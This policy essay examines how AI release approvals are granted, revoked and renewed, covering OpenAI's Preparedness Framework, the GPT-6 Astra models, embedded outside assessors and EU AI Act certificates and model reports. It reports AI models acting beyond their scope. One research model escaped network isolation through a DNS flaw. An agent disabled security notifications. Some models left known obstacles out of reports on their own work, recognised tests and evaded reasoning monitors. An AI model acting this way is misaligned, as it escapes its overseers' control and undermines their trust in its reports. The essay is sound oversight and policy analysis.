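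Such a tool helps defenders, who can fix the flaws first. It also makes customer vetting one of the main safeguards. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of the programme within weeks, so the risk will grow with the number of customers even if the model doesn't change. The approval should state how many customers it covers, and a much larger number should require a new approval.

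About 50 of the first 70 pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern alignment and "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The tests checked, among other things, whether the model obeyed warnings, misled users about broken tools or responded to unauthorised messages from other agents. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, ran some of the evaluations.

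Readers therefore know much more about this release than about the April 2025 GPT-4o update. But OpenAI does not seem to have published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or named the person who accepted the risk. Under the framework, that person was either Altman or someone he designated.

The timing is harder to defend than the amount of evidence. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High standard. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

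*Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI can argue that it complied. But OpenAI published it only two days before the release, when the model and most of its safeguards must already have existed. The water company, by contrast, set its 1% limit before testing. Astra's safeguards may well have been adequate, but a standard published so late is weak evidence that they were.

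### Permission to train

The Hugging Face breach happened before any decision to release the model, so a gate at launch couldn't have prevented it. OpenAI has since added checks to earlier stages. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour. In the post, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be difficult, because each new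 level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

By 18 November, safety cases were part of the process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The post divides a model's life into three stages:

- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no live internet access.
- In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work.
- In external deployment, customers get access.

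A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This makes sense because each move creates a different configured system, even if the model stays the same. A sandbox test can't establish what the model will do with a company's messages and code. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them, a mistake that a sandbox without Slack would not have revealed.

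Internal use also helps testers estimate how often rare failures occur. To show with 95% confidence that a model deletes files without permission in fewer than one task in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tasks with no such deletions. A company's employees can generate that many tasks much faster than test designers can. But OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers' work differs from that of other users, so a model that never fails this way inside the company may still do so in, say, an accountant's office.

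For the new reviews, OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that the board committee may oversee them, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the group reviews every covered deployment. To give the new reviews the same standing, OpenAI should specify who signs each one and when the group has to see it.

OpenAI withdrew its permission to train after another incident on 20 September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, a research model in training got round its network isolation. The model used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

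In the simple model's terms, this was a revocation. The case for allowing the training depended partly on isolation, which had failed. OpenAI was right to stop its other leading models as well as the one involved, because a fault in a shared safeguard weakens every approval that relies on it. The Office of Personnel Management had a similar problem with its support systems but kept them running.

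It is less clear how OpenAI authorised training to resume. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, so it was authorising a changed system. The mid-November article also says that training had "only recently" resumed, which is hard to reconcile with an 11-day halt in September unless OpenAI restarted different runs at different times. Neither news report names who ordered the halt or who approved the restart.

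OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't have to build its own off switch. But somebody has to notice the problem first. Faster detection would now do more good than a faster switch, because if an alert takes the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allowed in August, the switch accounts for only about 2% of the total delay.

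### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done. An agent with these faults might repair a customer's database by changing a second one that nobody had mentioned, then leave that change out of its report.

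Both faults are serious, but neither is one of the three capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks. They can still count under it, because a model at the High threshold in any category may also need a report on safeguards against misalignment. One argument OpenAI can make in such a report is that the model reliably follows instructions, and that argument would be weak if GPT-6.1 Astra strayed outside its instructions.

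OpenAI may instead have applied a separate standard for its products. Its September explanation sounds like a judgement about quality, whereas in November OpenAI described holding models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The difference matters for the next decision because a company can reasonably accept slightly worse quality for a faster model, but it shouldn't relax a safety requirement for the same reason.

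Either way, the decision shows that OpenAI's process can stop a release, which is better evidence of a working gate than a record of approvals. In April 2025, the company released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. This time it gave up a planned release of its most advanced model while competing closely with Anthropic, and released nothing in its place for nearly two months.

But outsiders can't tell how the gate worked. OpenAI appears not to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's test results, the score it needed or the name of the person who refused it. Companies usually publish system cards for the models they release, so the public learns least about the models they reject. Astra's results would be especially useful because they would show where OpenAI sets its threshold for release.

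The replacement makes the missing results more important. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which does worse on one measure of such reporting than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. The decision could still be sound, because GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than GPT-6.1 Astra and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the company can check this without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or a pass mark.

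An authorising official should also weigh the card's other findings. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, much of its value where it matters most. OpenAI's monitors can also use a model's actions, so they still have some value, but a safety case that relied on them for GPT-6 Astra would need new evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra.

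A model that recognises tests doesn't always look safer in them than it is in real use. *How we measure alignment* describes an OpenAI study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help OpenAI compare two versions of a model, even when the exact failure rate is unreliable.

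OpenAI sensibly concludes that evidence justifying confidence in one generation of models may be insufficient for the next, because a test environment that seemed realistic to the old models may be obviously artificial to the new ones. This amounts to an expiry rule based on model generations instead of dates. The rule would be stronger if OpenAI listed which tests it had retired for each release.

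### The outside assessors

Altman had promised outsiders a way to check more of this. On 12 September, he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

Mowshowitz sets out the terms in a separate post:

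| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader test of monitoring still under discussion |
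| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |

Depending on the project, the assessors can examine unreleased versions, training data, source code and monitoring records as well as the finished model. METR can set its own priorities within its one training run. This access could reveal problems that customers would not see.

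Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. As written, these terms are better than the veto that Anthropic held over METR's review.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what it was or how much it mattered.

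Critics say these terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of the NPR report, adds that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, so an employee with a serious concern would have to raise it with the company's knowledge.

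OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and all three regard the terms as a retreat. One, Tomek Korbak, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. The three may hold a grudge, but they know how OpenAI handles outside investigators, and the limits they object to are public.

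OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. These are fair points about a pilot, but a short project with an approved list of contacts isn't the employee-level access Altman promised. There are still good reasons to protect trade secrets and private messages, and a few months of narrow work may produce better findings than unlimited access with no plan.

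The choice of subjects for the four projects may be a bigger problem than the access. Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and wanted to examine internal incidents, which are also where OpenAI most needs an independent account. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may test that claim, but probably not before OpenAI has released several more models.

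The most useful project on release decisions is a second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If OpenAI shares the records for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Transluce could find out whether both models faced the same pass mark.

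## EU certificates and model reports: expiry written into law

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own deadlines and can change them, but in the European Union the AI Act of 2024 sets some end dates by law. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass a "conformity assessment" before anyone sells or uses them. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no certificate, but the companies that make the most powerful ones must assess the risks and report to the European Commission's AI Office. A hiring tool built on one of these models falls under both sets of rules, often with a different company responsible for each.

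The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus didn't change Article 44, which limits how long certificates last.

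### Which systems need a certificate

Certificates come from notified bodies, organisations that a national authority has approved to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, most uses in Annex III don't need a certificate, because the provider (usually the company that makes the system) does the assessment itself.

| System | Who assesses it | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
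| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the official EU standards | Four years |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding on public benefits | The provider | None, so there is no end date |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | Five years |

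The assessment includes data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but the Act sets no general pass mark for any of them. For example, a notified body can confirm that a provider measured its error rate properly, but the Act doesn't set a general maximum error rate.

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own documents and quality procedures, and someone signs a declaration of conformity with their name and job title. The declaration has no expiry date. The software that sorted disability claims in the earlier US example would be self-assessed under EU law, so its maker would not have to assess it again unless it changed. The lack of an expiry date matters more than whether a certificate lasts four years or five. The Commission can extend outside assessment to self-assessed uses without a new law, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to carry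 it out.

For products in Annex I, the Act relies on procedures that lawmakers wrote for the products themselves. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue that the resulting risk classification doesn't adequately account for risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems at all. The European Parliament and Council have since moved machinery out of this group, and the Commission must write separate AI requirements for machinery, to apply by August 2028.

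A provider of a biometric system can normally choose its notified body, which gives that body a reason to keep its customers happy. The Omnibus partly fixes this for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and appoints a notified body to act on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly.

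### How a certificate ends

Each certificate states how long it is valid, and the European Commission's *Article 44* sets only the maximum. A notified body could therefore give a fast-changing system a one-year certificate. The provider can ask for extensions of up to four or five years each, but every extension requires a reassessment, which rules out a blanket extension like the one at the US Office of Personnel Management.

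A certificate can also end early. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

EU law also provides a transition period, which ADAS lacked, for when a notified body loses its official status. Under *Article 36*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the body's certificates can stay provisionally valid if two conditions are met. The national authority must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take immediate responsibility for the systems in writing and finish its assessment within 12 months.

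### Substantial modifications and planned changes

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment even if the system's certificate has not expired. The same rule applies to self-assessed systems. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes a change as substantial if it gives the system a new intended purpose or may affect whether it complies, as a new software architecture might.

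There is an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to such a system don't require a new assessment if the provider planned them, documented them and included them in the first assessment. A fraud detector that updates itself every night could therefore keep its approval, as long as the updates stay within the plan.

Other cases are harder to classify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a hypothetical hiring tool that a retailer buys to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

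| Change to the hiring tool | Does it need a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for internal promotions, with staff performance data and a new video analysis feature | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for every advertised job | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because results may shift between demographic groups |
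| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, although no code has changed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, with a large effect on accuracy | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition means more work at the start and fewer reassessments later, but the plan can be so vague that it covers almost anything. For example, "We will update the language model from time to time" mentions the change in the last row of the table but sets no limit on it. A plan should count only if it also states which tests the new model has to pass.

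The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. For software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the plan could cover retraining on images from new makes of scanner, provided that the software still catches at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. It couldn't cover letting the software rule out strokes without a radiologist, because that would be a new use, and the manufacturer would have to apply again. The main difference is that the FDA reviews each plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a self-assessed system approves its own.

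An approved change to one AI system can cause problems in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its score under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system may now miss patients who are getting worse, because its vendor tested it with the old scores. Neither system has had a substantial modification, so nobody has to reassess the combination. R-BED has the same weakness when a record leaves out a dependency.

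The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If a provider launches a hiring tool in November 2027, just before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same tool without any conformity assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council wanted to spare companies from recertifying existing products, but the rule also gives providers a reason to leave a flawed design alone. Many tools built on hosted language models won't be able to stay unchanged for long, because suppliers retire old models.

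### The model report

The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed at all. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

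artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes how a signatory must decide, before releasing a model, whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and explains which levels it would accept. It must allow a safety margin for weak tests, abilities that emerge later and safeguards that users might get round. It must always consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

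Under the Code, the company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, a stricter rule than the one in Anthropic's own policy. But the company also chooses the criteria, so one determined to go ahead could accept large risks.

The result goes into a Safety and Security Model Report, which is the evidence bundle in this regime. It contains:

- a description of the model, its versions, its intended uses and the principles it should follow
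- the reasons for accepting the risks, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold
- an account of how the company made the decision, including any input from governments
- the results of the risk analysis and the tests, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures that protect the model from theft
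- the company's plans for developing models over the next six months
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none

The random samples are a good idea because they let the AI Office check the scoring for itself, but five is very few. If the scorer got one transcript in ten wrong, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a mistake. The AI Office can ask for more, and should do so routinely for the most serious risks.

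Under the Code, named executives are responsible for these risks, a board committee or similar body oversees them, and a senior executive from outside the business that creates the risks supports and monitors the process. This division of responsibility would have helped with the GPT-4o update, where the public still doesn't know who approved the launch. However, the AI Office receives the full report, and the public gets at most a summary.

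### Updates and the six-month rule

A company must update its report when something seriously weakens its reasons for accepting the risks. The triggers include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and the discovery that earlier tests were misleading. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Unlike R-BED's table of changes, the Code therefore covers changes in the outside world as well as changes to the model.

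For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't materially changed since the last report.
- The company intends to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model is at least as safe, on every risk the company has identified, as one that has already been through the process.

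A company's plan to launch a new model is a risky reason to excuse it from updating a report on an older one. If an update to one of OpenAI's reports had been due in late September, the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra could have excused the company from making it, even though the new model never came out. The exception should lapse if the launch doesn't happen within the month.

Missing the six-month deadline doesn't take a model off the market either. The company would be breaking its commitment, and the AI Office could act on that, but customers could keep using the model in the meantime. OpenAI's framework for meeting the Code has the same weakness.

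### Outside evaluators and the time they need

A signatory that releases a model without an outside evaluation has to justify this in its report. If it uses outside evaluators, it has to explain why it chose them and describe the access and resources they had. After launch, it must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including ones with few safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. It can't retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and it must normally let them publish within 30 business days.

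But access is of little use without enough time to run the tests. The Code requires rigorous tests that other people could reproduce and that bring out everything a model can do, and such tests are slow. Suppose an outside team wants to run an eight-hour task 300 times and can do ten runs at once. The runs alone would take ten days, not counting the time to read transcripts and repeat tests that broke. In three days, the team could complete only 90 runs. If none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3.3%, compared with 1% for 300 runs without a failure.

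A company under pressure to launch will be tempted to send evaluators the model at the last minute. Outside testers had only days with Claude Opus 4.6. Each report should therefore state how many working days the evaluators had with the version that went on sale, so that the AI Office can give their findings less weight if they mostly tested an earlier one.

### What the AI Office does with a report

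A signatory must deliver its report by launch. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, it can allow 15 more days for the full report, as long as an interim report arrives without delay. The AI Office may therefore read the full report after millions of people have started using the model.

The company accepts the risk and authorises the launch itself. The report it sends to the AI Office is not a licence application, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office raises no objection, it may have found the report convincing or may not have read it yet, so a company that described its model as "EU-approved" on this basis would be misleading its customers.

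The AI Office can still intervene afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and its fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A market restriction would work much like revoking an approval, although the Commission never granted one.

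Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information that the Commission sent in late August. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

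Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but requests about general-purpose models come under a different article of the Act, which may explain the confusion.

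*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Some of these questions came rather late. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and the report has to describe the harm and who suffered it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Either the companies didn't consider some incidents serious enough to report, or their reports left out information the Commission needed. Either would be a good reason to tighten the reporting rules.

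As of early December, the Commission doesn't seem to have announced a fine, a market restriction or a formal evaluation of a model under these powers. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters call on the Commission to use all of its powers if necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

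That will take more people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Starting with questions was reasonable, since a hasty fine could fail in court. But a company's answers are also self-reported, so the AI Office should soon rerun at least one important test itself and compare the result with the company's.

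### Multi-year certificates and frequent updates

OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in 15 months, so a four-year certificate could stay valid through several generations of the model a product is built on. Under the Code, a company might update its report on a leading model eight times in those four years.

The reply is that the end date is only a backstop. A substantial modification already requires a new assessment, providers have to monitor their systems and report serious incidents, and a notified body can suspend a certificate at any time. This is convincing for a face-matching system whose provider controls the model and rarely changes it. Repeating the same tests on such a system every six months would reveal little and keep assessors from examining new systems.

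It is less convincing for a product that runs on another company's model. The provider has to notice that the model has changed and decide whether the change is substantial, and it has a financial reason to call the change routine. If the provider misses a substantial change at a random point in a four-year term, the next full assessment will be two years away on average, compared with 45 days under the water company's 90-day approval.

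Monitoring may not reveal the problem sooner. If an update makes a hiring tool rank older applicants lower, there is no crash or breach to report, and rejected applicants can't see how it ranked everyone else. Providers of hiring tools also assess them without a notified body, so there is no certificate to expire and no later assessment to catch the mistake.

A sensible compromise would be to keep the long-lasting certificates and add a short, fixed set of tests every six months, including measurements of error rates for different groups of people. Providers of self-assessed systems would also have to run the tests and keep the results for the national authority. Most of the tests would already exist from the first assessment, so the extra cost should be small. The Commission could recommend these tests in its guidance on monitoring plans, which it must publish, with a template, by 2 September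 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.
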